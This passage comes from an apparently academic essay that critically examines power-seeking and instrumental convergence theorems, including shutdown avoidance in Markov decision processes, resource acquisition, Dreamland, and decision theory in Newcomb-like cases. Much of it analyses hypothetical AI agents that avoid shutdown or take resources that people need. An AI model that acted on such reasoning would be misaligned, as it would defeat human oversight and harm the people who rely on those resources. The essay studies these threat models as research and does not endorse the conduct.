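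If the agent can stay in the hub forever, the hub meets this condition, since staying in the hub is a copy of staying shut down. If a reward function favours shutdown, it must give shutdown a higher reward than the hub, or the agent would do at least as well by staying in the hub. Swapping the two rewards makes the hub the better choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the hub, so shutdown can never be the better choice under a majority of reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the chance that the hub is better is 1/2 + γ/4.

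If the agent has to leave the hub after one step, the hub's options no longer include a copy of the shutdown option, and shutdown can be the better choice more often. Suppose we assign the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.95, 0.8 and 0 in all 120 possible ways to five states: the start, the hub, shutdown and the two permanent states. With a discount factor of 0.5, shutdown is better in 70 cases and the hub in 50. Most of the rewards are close to the highest, so the agent gains little from choosing between the permanent states, and the hub it must pass through first may be the one bad state. The same problem arises with resources if the agent has to pass through states where it can't stay.

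Their other main result, Theorem 6.13, avoids this difficulty by letting the discount factor go to 1. The agent then cares only about its average reward in the long run, which depends on how much of its time it ends up spending in each state. If one set of possible long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Of the 120 cases above, 80 now favour the hub and 40 favour shutdown.

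Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown if a model represents it as a single state with no exit and the agent could settle somewhere else. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing the usual score with arbitrary rewards. In one position, the player dies at once by going left, and can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going any other way. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does better by not going left. The corollary doesn't imply that the agent will try to live as long as possible. The "game over" screen shows how things stood when the player died, so a later death can count as a different end state. The result depends on how finely the model distinguishes ways of living and dying, and one of Thorstad's objections relies on this.

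Defining power as average achievable reward does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. With uniform rewards and a discount factor of 1, one act leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the act that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3. From the more powerful state, an agent can reach everything worth reaching from the other state, plus one more thing. Only agents that want that extra thing have a reason to go there, and for the rest it is a detour. Power depends on how much agents gain, while the probability that an act is optimal depends only on how many agents do better by it.

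### A model with resources in it

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and each region's share determines what the agent can do there. The agent's actions change the region's state and may use up or produce resources. A resource is anything that makes further actions available, including technology.

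The agent's utility is the sum of a utility for each region and depends only on the final state of the universe, so the agent doesn't care how long anything takes or what it has to do along the way. The model has no randomness, and the agent picks the best possible strategy.

An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. For example, it might care about paperclips in its factories and not at all about a distant forest. The question is whether it will leave the forest alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an act null if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of acts in one region that produces new resources, and in which every act returns all the resources put into it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

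Theorem 1 establishes only a possibility. If there is an optimal strategy and a cheap lunch in the forest that uses only resources the strategy leaves free, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null act in the forest. A strategy that leaves the forest alone might do equally well.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent must act. Let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from the forest. Suppose there is a better strategy for those other regions that needs extra resources, and a cheap lunch in the forest such that:

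1. the cheap lunch uses only resources that the better strategy does not need elsewhere;
2. the cheap lunch supplies the extra resources in time for each step of the better strategy;
3. the better strategy gives more utility than u.

If the agent is indifferent to the forest, every optimal strategy then includes a non-null act there.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the forest to a limited extent. If Δu is the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the forest, the conclusion still holds provided that the better strategy gives more than u + Δu. Suppose the agent can make 100 paperclips without the forest's resources and 150 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the forest is worth 30 paperclips to the agent, it will take resources from the forest, because 150 is more than 130. If the difference is worth 60 paperclips, the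 theorem doesn't settle whether it will.

The proofs are easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out. An agent that could get more of what it wants by using something it doesn't care about will use it. The theorems concern a given agent in a given universe, so they don't establish what fraction of agents with randomly drawn goals would satisfy the third condition. If each region's utilities are independent draws from a continuous distribution, no agent is exactly indifferent to any region, so Theorem 3 is the one that bears on convergence. It applies to an agent only if the resources are worth more to it than anything that could happen to the region they come from.

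A non-null act could also be small, such as picking up one fallen branch. To show how an agent might use up a whole region, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe made of bits. Each region is a row of m bits, which can be 0, 1 or permanently burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and the agent can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it is indifferent to. If the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one, because as long as two bits remain there, the agent could burn them and get another 1 somewhere else.

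If the agent does care about the region and wants 1s there too, it still sets the bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most a single 0. So the agent's concern for a region does not protect what other people value in it.

### The cost of getting resources

All three results become weaker when acquiring resources uses up a lot of what the agent already has. In the bit universe, burning a bit requires no energy. If the agent had to use one unit of energy to reach each bit, it would gain no net energy from burning them and would have no reason to touch the region.

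Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend to allow for investments that pay off later, such as solar panels, which take energy to build and then return it. But their definition of a cheap lunch requires every act to return the resources put into it, and building a solar panel doesn't do this until the panel has produced as much energy as it took to build. An agent might well build the panels anyway, but the theorems as stated don't show that it will.

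They argue separately that an agent would need to use few resources to gain more. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules (about 3 kilowatt-hours) of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold on average about ten times that much energy. They find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would not gain a surplus from the Earth's surface, since people already do. They add that richer sources elsewhere, such as sunlight in the asteroid belt, would not make the Earth safe, because the agent could use both. That seems right for an agent that can do many things at once and has no use for the Earth as it is. But the claim that few resources would be needed is an estimate about energy and technology, and the theorems do not support it. It also leaves out the resources needed to overcome people who object.

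In Turner and colleagues' model, gathering resources can involve delay or risk. Delay doesn't matter in Theorem 6.13, because the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. It would spend a million years gathering steel to make its final state slightly better. Risk still matters, because it affects where the agent ends up. Suppose such an agent can settle now in one of two permanent states, or gather resources first and then settle in one of four others, and all the rewards are independent and uniform. It gathers with probability 67%. If each attempt to gather has a 25% chance of failing and leaving the agent stuck in some further state, that probability falls to 55%. It falls to 45% if the chance of failure is 50%, and the agent is equally likely to gather or settle now when the chance of failure is about 36%. The theorem doesn't cover these risky cases, because a gamble on where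 to settle is not a copy of settling somewhere for certain. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their conditions hard to meet.

Tarsney acknowledges the same weakness in his own results. He writes that most real choices involve trade-offs, with each act closing off possibilities that another would leave open, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever hold exactly. He defends them as useful idealisations, like economists' results about infinitely repeated games.

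The formal results fit some instrumental goals better than others. Information fits well because an agent that learns something for free can always ignore it and act as it would have done, so it loses no lotteries. Survival fits if we suppose that a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Tarsney calls the link to resources "a bit more tenuous", because it assumes that money, energy or computing power would help the agent achieve any end. Even if having resources would help with any end, the agent has to give something up to get them. For example, once it has spent a year looking for steel, it can no longer bring about any outcome in which it started building that year.

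### From options to control

Thorstad objects that the theorems don't establish the premise needed to argue that AI agents will disempower humanity, which is that many agents would pursue some instrumental goal that far. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. According to Thorstad, avoiding shutdown matters later in the argument, to explain why people couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try.

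Turner and colleagues connect their formal results to resources in one sentence, where they "conjecture" that agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to support this conjecture. One is to argue that an agent can keep its options open only by taking as many resources as possible. He answers, following Gallow, that removing people might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with, and that an agent could value its options without doing something catastrophic to keep them. The other is to argue that agents seek power and that power is dangerous. But power here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

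I think he is right about the gap. Turner and colleagues present the step as a conjecture, so his complaint applies most to people who cite their theorems as proof of it. The whale example is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that wants only to save whales might still take resources that people need. The example shows that the theorems don't settle the question.

Thorstad (2024) objects differently to Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper that covers more of these results. He says that their premises might well lead to the catastrophic conclusion if true, but that these premises concern how an agent weighs one value against another, so the argument no longer rests on instrumental convergence. He is partly right. The agent's acts in the forest are purely instrumental, since it takes the wood only for use elsewhere. But it takes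 the wood only if the gain exceeds Δu, and the theorem gives no reason to think that this is true for most goals.

The gap between options and resources is narrowest for an agent that could gain control of nearly everything. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has the largest possible set of lotteries available, so no agent would prefer another position for its options. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In the example of the bridge, the tower and the ship, an agent with its original funds would accept at least a 20% risk of its worst outcome, and in some cases almost 40%, for complete control over what the city builds. For extra funds alone, it would accept a risk of between 11% and 25%.

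Tarsney adds that an agent might still decline if its prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up too much. He also proves that no measure of power can predict, for every pair of positions, which one an agent is more likely to choose without further assumptions about its goals. He thinks his results would be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it closes off other attractive options. A paperclip maker deciding whether to look for more steel is usually in that kind of world, and whether it looks depends on what it would have to give up to do so.

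## How much depends on which goals count as random?

An agent's goals can concern final outcomes (as in Tarsney's results), the states it passes through (as in those of Turner and colleagues), or whole histories (as in Gallow's). Depending on the kind of goal, the same faultless planner in the same environment may be no more likely to develop technology than to do anything else, or it may be certain to develop it.

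### A four-step example

The commenter on Gallow's draft described a world of a thousand numbers, which the agent changes a little at each step. If the agent improves its technology early, its later changes are ten times as large. In the final version, nothing happens by chance, and technology doesn't alter how many acts are available. This excludes the two effects Gallow had weighed, extra plans and unpredictability, but the commenter still predicted early investment in technology.

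A much smaller, purely illustrative model shows what that prediction depends on. The world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent makes four moves. On its first move, the agent can add 1, subtract 1 or develop technology, which leaves the number unchanged. On each of the three later moves, it must add or subtract 1, or 10 if it has technology.

| First move | Complete histories | Final numbers within reach |
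| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 | 8 | −2, 0, 2, 4 |
| Subtract 1 | 8 | −4, −2, 0, 2 |
| Technology | 8 | −30, −10, 10, 30 |

The agent always follows the best plan for its goals. Only the way we draw those goals changes:

| How we draw the agent's goals | Chance that technology is a best first move |
| --- | --- |
| An independent utility for each history | 33% |
| An independent utility for each final number | 44% |
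| It wants to end near a target, equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 40 | 82.5% |
| It wants the number as high as possible, or as low as possible | 100% |

With an independent utility for each history, technology begins eight of 24 equally promising histories, so its chance is 1/3. If the agent cares only about the final number, there are nine possibilities, and each first move keeps four of them within reach. Each move therefore has a 4/9 chance of keeping the best one available. (These chances add up to more than 1 because adding and subtracting share three final numbers.)

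An agent with a target prefers the final number closest to that target. Without technology it can finish at most 4 from zero, and with technology it finishes at least 10 from zero. The halfway point is 7, so technology is better for any target more than 7 from zero, which covers 66 of the 80 units. An agent that wants an extreme number always prefers 30 to 4, or −30 to −4.

The commenter suggested drawing the utility function from the kind of distribution they named first or from "any other high entropy distribution", meaning one that builds in little information. They later added that the result would depend "a little" on the setup. In the four-step example, the result depends almost entirely on the setup. Drawing each history's utility independently builds in about as little information as possible, yet it completely removes the bias towards technology.

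### Similar outcomes and similar values

The commenter first suggested a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions that lets us specify how closely the values at different points are correlated. Usually nearby points get similar values. Another reader of the draft objected to Gallow's independence condition, arguing that if two possible worlds share many features, we should expect an agent to value them similarly. For example, an agent that likes the number to end at 2 will probably like it to end at 4 nearly as much.

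As an extreme case of this similarity, suppose the agent doesn't care about the differences between −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so all five have the same utility, while −30, −10, 10 and 30 each have their own. There are now five independent utilities, four of which the agent can reach only with technology, and technology is best 80% of the time.

Similarity can also count against technology. A piano tuner might care a lot about the difference between 2 and 4 but regard 10, 30 and their negatives as equally useless. If those four numbers share one utility and the five small ones each have their own, technology is best only one time in six. So giving similar outcomes similar values favours whichever move lets the agent choose among outcomes it would distinguish, which isn't always the move that gains resources.

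In this example, an agent that has technology can no longer make small changes. If it could choose between ±1 and ±10 at each later step, there would be 64 histories that began with technology and only 16 that didn't. Technology would then be best 80% of the time with independent utilities for histories, and 76% of the time with independent utilities for final numbers. Real technology often adds abilities without removing old ones, and then the bias doesn't depend on any similarity between outcomes. But getting technology still uses up a move, so even in this version the agent has only three moves left and can't end at 4.

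The goals people usually mention when they argue for instrumental convergence are highly structured. Turner and colleagues point to Atari games, where avoiding death helps both an agent that wants to finish the game and one that is only curious. Both goals depend on a few general features of what happens, such as how far the player gets, and staying alive improves those features. Many goals like this come easily to mind, which may be why convergence seems obvious. But goals that people can easily describe are not a random sample of all the utility functions an agent could have.

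### Goals about acts as well as results

The example gives 33% or 44% depending on whether the agent can care about how the number got to where it is. If it can, we can pair each history that begins by adding 1 with one that begins with technology and then has the same ups and downs. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns an agent that would add 1 first into one that would start with technology, so there are equally many of each. The same pairing works for any two first moves.

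The swap works because each first move leads to the same number of histories. Suppose we add a fourth first move, "disconnect", after which the number stays at 0. The agent still presses its up and down buttons three times, but they no longer do anything. The chance that disconnecting is a best first move depends on what its goals can be about:

| What the agent's utilities are attached to | Possibilities after disconnecting | Possibilities in all | Chance that disconnecting is a best first move |
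| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything it does and sees | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| The sequence of numbers it sees | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| The final number | 1 | 9 | 11% |

If acts count, a goal can rank the eight ways of pressing dead buttons differently, and disconnecting does as well as any other move. If only the sequence of numbers counts, those eight histories become one, and disconnecting does much worse. It does somewhat better if only the final number counts, because many different sequences end at the same number. Even then, disconnecting is never the only best move, because the agent can also reach 0 without it.

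The bias against losing control requires the agent to care about results more than about its own acts. If every history has an independent utility, any pattern of behaviour is as likely to be the best as any other, and the agent would seem to an observer to be twitching at random. It would still be planning perfectly, because its utility function assigns the highest value to that sequence of movements.

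Gallow counts such agents along with all the others, but people who expect instrumental convergence nearly always have in mind agents that want the world to be a certain way, for example to contain paperclips. This restriction is reasonable, and many of the agents people have reason to build would satisfy it. But it is an assumption about final goals, so people can't rely on it if they claim to argue from complete ignorance of those goals.

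The distinction between results and acts also depends on how we describe the results. If the machine in the example kept a log of every move, each history would end in a different final state, and the chance that technology was best would fall from 4/9 back to 1/3. Most real-world acts leave traces, so the answer depends on whether the agent cares about those traces or only about the number.

### Can any distribution claim to be the right one?

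Some critics doubt that there is a correct distribution over goals that could settle the question. A reader of Gallow's draft called the ideas of a "randomly selected goal" and of "most goals" highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst. The reader accepted only one measure as non-arbitrary, the one that comes from the training procedure people actually use to create AI systems.

For agents with targets, the result depends heavily on the range of targets we include, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply any particular range. When we gave each target between −40 and 40 the same chance, technology was best 82.5% of the time. The figure is 50% for targets between −14 and 14, and 93% for targets between −100 and 100.

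The result also depends on how we spread the probability within the range. Suppose the target is between 1 and 40 in size, positive or negative, but we treat each doubling as equally likely, so a target between 1 and 2 has the same chance as one between 20 and 40. Developing technology is then best 47% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals could defend either way of spreading the probability, but the two give different answers to whether the agent will probably develop technology.

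Gallow told another critic that he had tried to be charitable to the convergence thesis by using the most natural distribution he could think of. If it was the wrong one, he wanted to know which distribution would make sense of the claim that an agent's desires are likely to favour seeking power. It is fair to ask this of anyone who says that most goals favour resources. The same question applies to Gallow's own conclusion, since he found no general bias towards resources under one particular way of drawing goals.

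Tarsney tries to avoid choosing one distribution over goals by requiring a result to hold for every distribution that meets his three weak conditions. He leaves out independence because ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't justify assuming it.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

The price of assuming so little is that no ranking of all positions can be a convergent instrumental goal, which is Tarsney's Proposition 5. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, the choice looks like this:

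- Eliminate: the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/9.
- Boost: the agent raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/12, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1. If it eliminates the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it boosts a good one, the bad outcome still has a 1/12 chance, so the agent's expected utility is 11/12. The agent therefore eliminates the bad outcome.

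An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its favourite has a 1/9 chance of happening if the agent eliminates another outcome and a 1/4 chance if the agent boosts the favourite, so the agent chooses to boost it.

Tarsney's conditions don't determine which kind of agent to expect. A population of only one kind would break the rule against excluding utility functions, but he can satisfy the rule by adding a tiny proportion of every other kind. The conditions therefore allow one distribution under which agents almost always eliminate and another under which they almost always boost. Any ranking of one position above the other would fail for one of these populations.

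A little algebra gives the rule for every other agent in this example. Let M be the utility of its best outcome, m the utility of its worst and a the average over all ten. Boosting is better exactly when

a < 0.6M + 0.4m

The agent boosts if its average outcome is less than 60% of the way from the worst to the best. If we draw the ten utilities independently from a uniform distribution, about 89% of agents meet this condition. So this case has a clear answer once we choose a distribution, but the answer depends on which one we choose.

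Tarsney considers measuring an agent's power as the highest probability it could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. By this measure, boosting gives slightly more power than eliminating, about 0.58 against 0.56. But a population of easily pleased agents would nearly always choose the position with less power.

The same problem arises when resources are useful for different things. Savings and insurance mainly protect against a few terrible outcomes, while a research laboratory might offer a better chance of one extraordinary outcome. Agents with most goals might want both, but if they could have only one, their choice would depend on whether they are easy or hard to please.

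### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the counting of options to argue against the conclusion that agents will avoid shutdown. He starts from an environment that Turner and colleagues use, where the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room contains a few states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state, so most ways of assigning rewards favour entering a room over shutting down.

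Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem the agent tends to do best by entering it. Designers could make every state in Dreamland harmless, for example by having the agent count a different number of sheep in each.

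Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two possible answers. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would regard all those states as much the same. But then the number of states no longer matters, and they can't argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state. He has some sympathy for the second answer.

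The four-step example shows how much it matters which goals count as random. Suppose the agent can also go to sleep and choose among 27 dreams, or stay awake and choose among the nine final numbers. If all 36 outcomes have independent utilities, it goes to sleep 75% of the time. If it values all the dreams alike, they count as a single outcome and it goes to sleep 10% of the time.

The second answer is surely the right one for most goals people worry about. A paperclip maker wouldn't go to Dreamland to choose how many sheep to count, because none of those states contains any paperclips. This doesn't rescue the original argument, but a better one would have to assume that agents are likely to distinguish among outcomes they can reach by staying active, and less likely to distinguish among those that remain after shutdown. That is plausible for an agent whose goals concern the outside world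 but false for one that cares only about its dreams, and we can't learn which kind of agent we have by counting states.

### What the count says about a particular agent

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about how a given agent will behave from counting rearranged rewards. He calls this objection motivational inertness. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states in the right room, we get an agent that goes right. But the original agent acts on its own values and doesn't consider the swapped ones in its reasoning.

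He supposes that Turner and colleagues have in mind agents that could easily have existed instead of the actual one. On that reading, an agent wants to shut down only by luck, and designers who build many similar agents should expect most of them to resist being shut down.

Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have been that person, even with a different upbringing. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one, even though it would increase the share of ways to rearrange his values that favour a crime. That share would be three-quarters if he could also blackmail or murder her, and nine-tenths if the list had nine crimes.

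This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the count as a fact about a particular agent's psychology. But the count could also be used to summarize what an observer should expect when they know nothing about the agent's goals. The robbery example seems absurd because we know a lot about people and how they acquire their values. If we knew nothing about an agent's origins, we would have less reason to dismiss the rearranged values. Thorstad also argues that a superintelligent agent would need only imperfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. Counting permutations cannot establish or refute that claim, because it concerns how AI systems acquire their goals in training.

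### Rather than what?

So far we have asked which of several acts is best for an agent, but many statements of instrumental convergence make only the looser claim that resources would promote most goals. The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this claim is incomplete until we know what the alternative is.

The natural definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but this leaves open what the act is being compared with. Sharadin's example is an academic called Artie, who will probably publish regularly and so has about a 91% chance of getting tenure. If Artie publishes only occasionally, the chance is 75%, and without any publications it is 0.1%. Publishing occasionally therefore makes tenure less likely than it was beforehand, but much more likely than publishing nothing would. Sharadin concludes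 that an act promotes a goal only relative to some other act.

Sharadin then applies this to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this tells us little about what an agent will do, since it will rarely have only those two options. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate amount would be more worrying, but for many goals it makes no difference. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum right now, a million dollars gives him no better chance than one dollar. If he wanted to be middle class, a million dollars might prevent that.

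An agent that maximises expected utility already makes the comparison he asks for, because it compares each act with all the others, including more modest ways of acquiring resources. None of the formal results therefore depends on the looser notion. His argument does count against informal arguments for instrumental convergence that show that having some resources is better than having none and then conclude that having more is always better.

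Sharadin also considers a different definition, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain counted brings the world closer to the goal. Acquiring a warehouse full of computers doesn't, because no more sand has been counted. On this definition, acquiring resources promotes only goals that mention resources. But it would also mean that filling up a car doesn't promote the goal of reaching another city, since a full tank leaves you just as far away, even though an agent that plans ahead would fill up the car. Sharadin recognises that defenders of this definition usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question of alternatives.

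Most of Bostrom's examples are what Sharadin calls open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended. Whether they are depends, again, on which distribution of goals we choose. He adds that Gallow's billionaire point also applies to open-ended goals, since an extreme amount of resources may not be worth the trouble and risk of pursuing them.

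### Goals that need few resources

An easily satisfied agent may still want more than it strictly needs, because extra resources can protect it against failure. In a variant of the four-step example, the first move always works, but each later move has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the number unchanged. The agent wants the final number to reach some threshold and doesn't care how far the number exceeds it.

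| Threshold | Chance of success if it adds 1 first | Chance of success if it develops technology first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 99.9% |

An agent with a threshold of 1 is better off without technology, because it succeeds on its first move and can't lose what it has gained. With a threshold of 3, the agent could succeed with small steps, but technology makes success more likely. Tarsney's interiority result also covers easily satisfied agents when its strict condition is met.

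But the gain can be very small, which limits what the agent will risk for it. Suppose an agent's best possible outcome has a utility of 1, its worst has a utility of 0, and it can already expect v. Since nothing it acquires can raise its utility above 1, an attempt with a probability p of causing the worst outcome has an expected utility of at most 1 − p. The agent will therefore never accept a risk greater than 1 − v. The agent with a threshold of 3 can already expect 0.972, so it wouldn't accept more than a 2.8% risk of complete failure even to control the whole world. For the technology in the example, its limit is about 2.7%. An agent with a threshold of 5 has no chance without technology, so it would accept almost any risk to get it.

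This answers part of the worry about resource acquisition. If taking over a steelworks is dangerous for the agent, an easily satisfied paperclip maker will probably leave it alone, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible might try. But the easily satisfied agent is held back only by risks to its own goal. If it could take the steel without risk or loss to itself, even a gain of one-tenth of a percentage point would be reason enough, however much other people needed the steel. If somebody were able to threaten what it has, it would be fairly easy to deter, because a small chance of losing that outweighs everything it stands to gain.

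## Does the result require a particular answer to Newcomb's problem?

We have worked out what many different agents would do without asking whether they would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. We didn't need to ask, because how an agent decided affected nothing in those examples except through what the agent did. For instance, whether there was steel in the ground didn't depend on what kind of agent came looking for it. Where that condition fails, decision theorists disagree, and an agent's decision theory can affect whether it wants free information and which resources it acquires, but not whether having more resources would be useful to it.

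### One formula, three sets of probabilities

The three decision theories differ only in how they calculate P_A, the probabilities on the supposition that the agent does A. To show how, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, separate the things that the act can influence, C, from the things that it can't, K. Evidential and causal decision theorists then use these formulas:

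Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K, A) × U(K, C, A)

Causal: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, A) × U(K, C, A)

In each line, the first sum runs over the possible values of K and the second over those of C. The lines differ only in the first term. An evidential decision theorist (evidentialist) uses the probability of K given that the agent does A, while a causal decision theorist (causalist) uses the probability of K without conditioning on the act.

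Functional decision theorists use the causal formula but sort things into K and C differently. They put whatever the agent's decision procedure can influence into C, even if the influence isn't causal, so an accurate prediction belongs there.

Here is what each theory gives for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and for the paperclip maker's search for steel:

| Theory | Chance of the million if you take one box | Chance of the million if you take both | Chance of finding steel if you search |
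| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | 99% | 1% | 80% |
| Causal | q | q | 80% |
| Functional | 99% | 1% | 80% |

Here q is whatever probability the causal decision theorist already gives to the million being in the box. The theories agree about the steel, as they do whenever the world depends on the decision only through the act.

This condition can fail even without a highly accurate predictor. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) describes a predictor that scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. The correlation can be very weak, because with Newcomb's payoffs an evidentialist takes only the opaque box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But Wells points out that an act gives you no evidence about a property you already know you have. If an observer puts the million in the box for anyone with blue eyes, and you know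 the colour of your own eyes, an evidentialist would advise you to take both boxes.

### What the proofs use

Gallow's propositions hold for any of these ways of calculating P_A. To prove Proposition 3, he writes the difference between the expected utilities of A and B as

Σ [P_A(w) − P_B(w)] × [U(w) − μ]

The bracketed terms on the right are random, independent and symmetric about zero, so the total is symmetric about zero too, whatever fixed numbers are on the left. An evidentialist and a causalist may put different numbers on the left, but each is still equally likely to prefer A or B.

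So Proposition 3 applies even to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a history records how many boxes the agent took and whether the million was there. We draw a utility for each of the four possible histories from the same normal distribution, so most of these agents have no particular interest in money. Half of them take one box, whether they are evidentialists or causalists with any fixed q. With q at 50%, about a quarter of the agents would choose differently under the other theory, but as many would switch to one box as to two.

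The agent's decision theory can change the size of other biases. Consider a version of the problem in which the agent can also walk away, which leads to one history for certain. With randomly drawn goals, an evidentialist walks away 33% of the time and a causalist with q at 50% does so 37% of the time. The causalist regards both one-boxing and two-boxing as gambles on what is in the opaque box, while the evidentialist is nearly certain what it would find after either, so by Proposition 4 walking away has a bigger advantage for the causalist.

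Gallow's proofs keep the probabilities fixed while the utilities vary. But a causalist that knows its own goals may be able to tell what it will choose, and therefore what an accurate predictor has put in the box. Its probability q then depends on its utilities, and the proofs don't cover that case. This happens only in Newcomb-like decisions, so it doesn't affect the search for steel.

The Markov decision processes that Turner and colleagues use exclude predictors, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose we build Newcomb's problem in one, with a first step that fills the opaque box or leaves it empty and a second step at which the agent chooses. The chance that the first step fills the box cannot depend on what the agent would do at the second. If that chance is 50%, taking one box yields $500,000 on average and taking both yields $501,000, so the best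 policy is to take both.

The model represents a problem in which a coin toss, rather than a prediction, decides whether the box is full. Everybody takes both boxes in that problem, so the result doesn't favor the causalists. Theorems about Markov decision processes therefore don't rely on any answer to Newcomb's problem, and they don't show what would happen in it either.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also excludes a predictor, since what happens in each region depends only on its state and on what the agent does there. Tarsney's results start from the set of lotteries available to the agent. Any theory that assigns a lottery to each plan could supply that set, but in a Newcomb-like problem different theories would supply different sets. An evidentialist would say that a 99% chance of the million is available, while a causalist with q at 50% would say it isn't.

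### Pay for Ignorance

Gallow includes one Newcomb-like case, which he calls Pay for Ignorance. An agent wants only paperclips and values each one equally. At stage 1 it can give away 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 it can give away one or none. Yesterday, someone analysed its program and predicted whether it would give away the single paperclip at stage 2. If they predicted that it would, they awarded it 100 paperclips in advance. The predictions are never wrong, and the agent knows all this.

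The 90 paperclips buy ignorance. If the agent keeps them, it learns the prediction before stage 2, and if it pays, it doesn't. These are the final totals:

| What the agent does | Predicted to pay 1 | Predicted not to pay 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays 90, then pays 1 | 9 | −91 |
| Pays 90, then keeps 1 | 10 | −90 |
| Keeps 90, then pays 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Keeps 90, then keeps 1 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the agent is an evidentialist and a sophisticated chooser, so it first works out what it would do at stage 2. If it knew the prediction, it would keep the single paperclip, since 100 is more than 99 and 0 is more than −1. The predictor would have foreseen this, so the agent expects to finish with 0 if it learns the prediction. If it gives away 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, then giving up the single paperclip at stage 2 will be strong evidence that it has the 100. It will therefore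 give up the single paperclip and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. Since 9 is more than 0, the agent gives away the 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

A resolute evidentialist compares whole plans. The best plan is to keep the 90 and then pay the single paperclip whatever the prediction is, which gives the agent 99. It carries out this plan even though paying no longer maximises expected utility once it knows the prediction. Gallow adds that the same agent would keep the paperclip if it started in stage 2 already knowing the prediction, because it would have no earlier plan to follow.

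The sophisticated agent would trade up to 90 paperclips for a device that forced it to hand over the single paperclip, because the device would raise its expected total from 9 to 99. A resolute agent doesn't need the device, because it would hand over the paperclip anyway.

A causalist finishes with nothing in this case, however it handles sequences of choices. The prediction has already been made, so the causalist counts any paperclip it gives away as a pure loss and gives none away at either stage. Gallow says that he could have made the same points about a causalist, but he would need to change the timing so that the agent chose its plan before the prediction and could influence it. A functional decision theorist would finish with 99 paperclips if its procedure gave up the single paperclip even after learning the prediction, because the predictor would then have awarded the 100. It would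 therefore have no reason to give up paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

The commenter on Gallow's draft thought he should have left this case out, but Gallow kept it in the published paper to illustrate the two ways of choosing.

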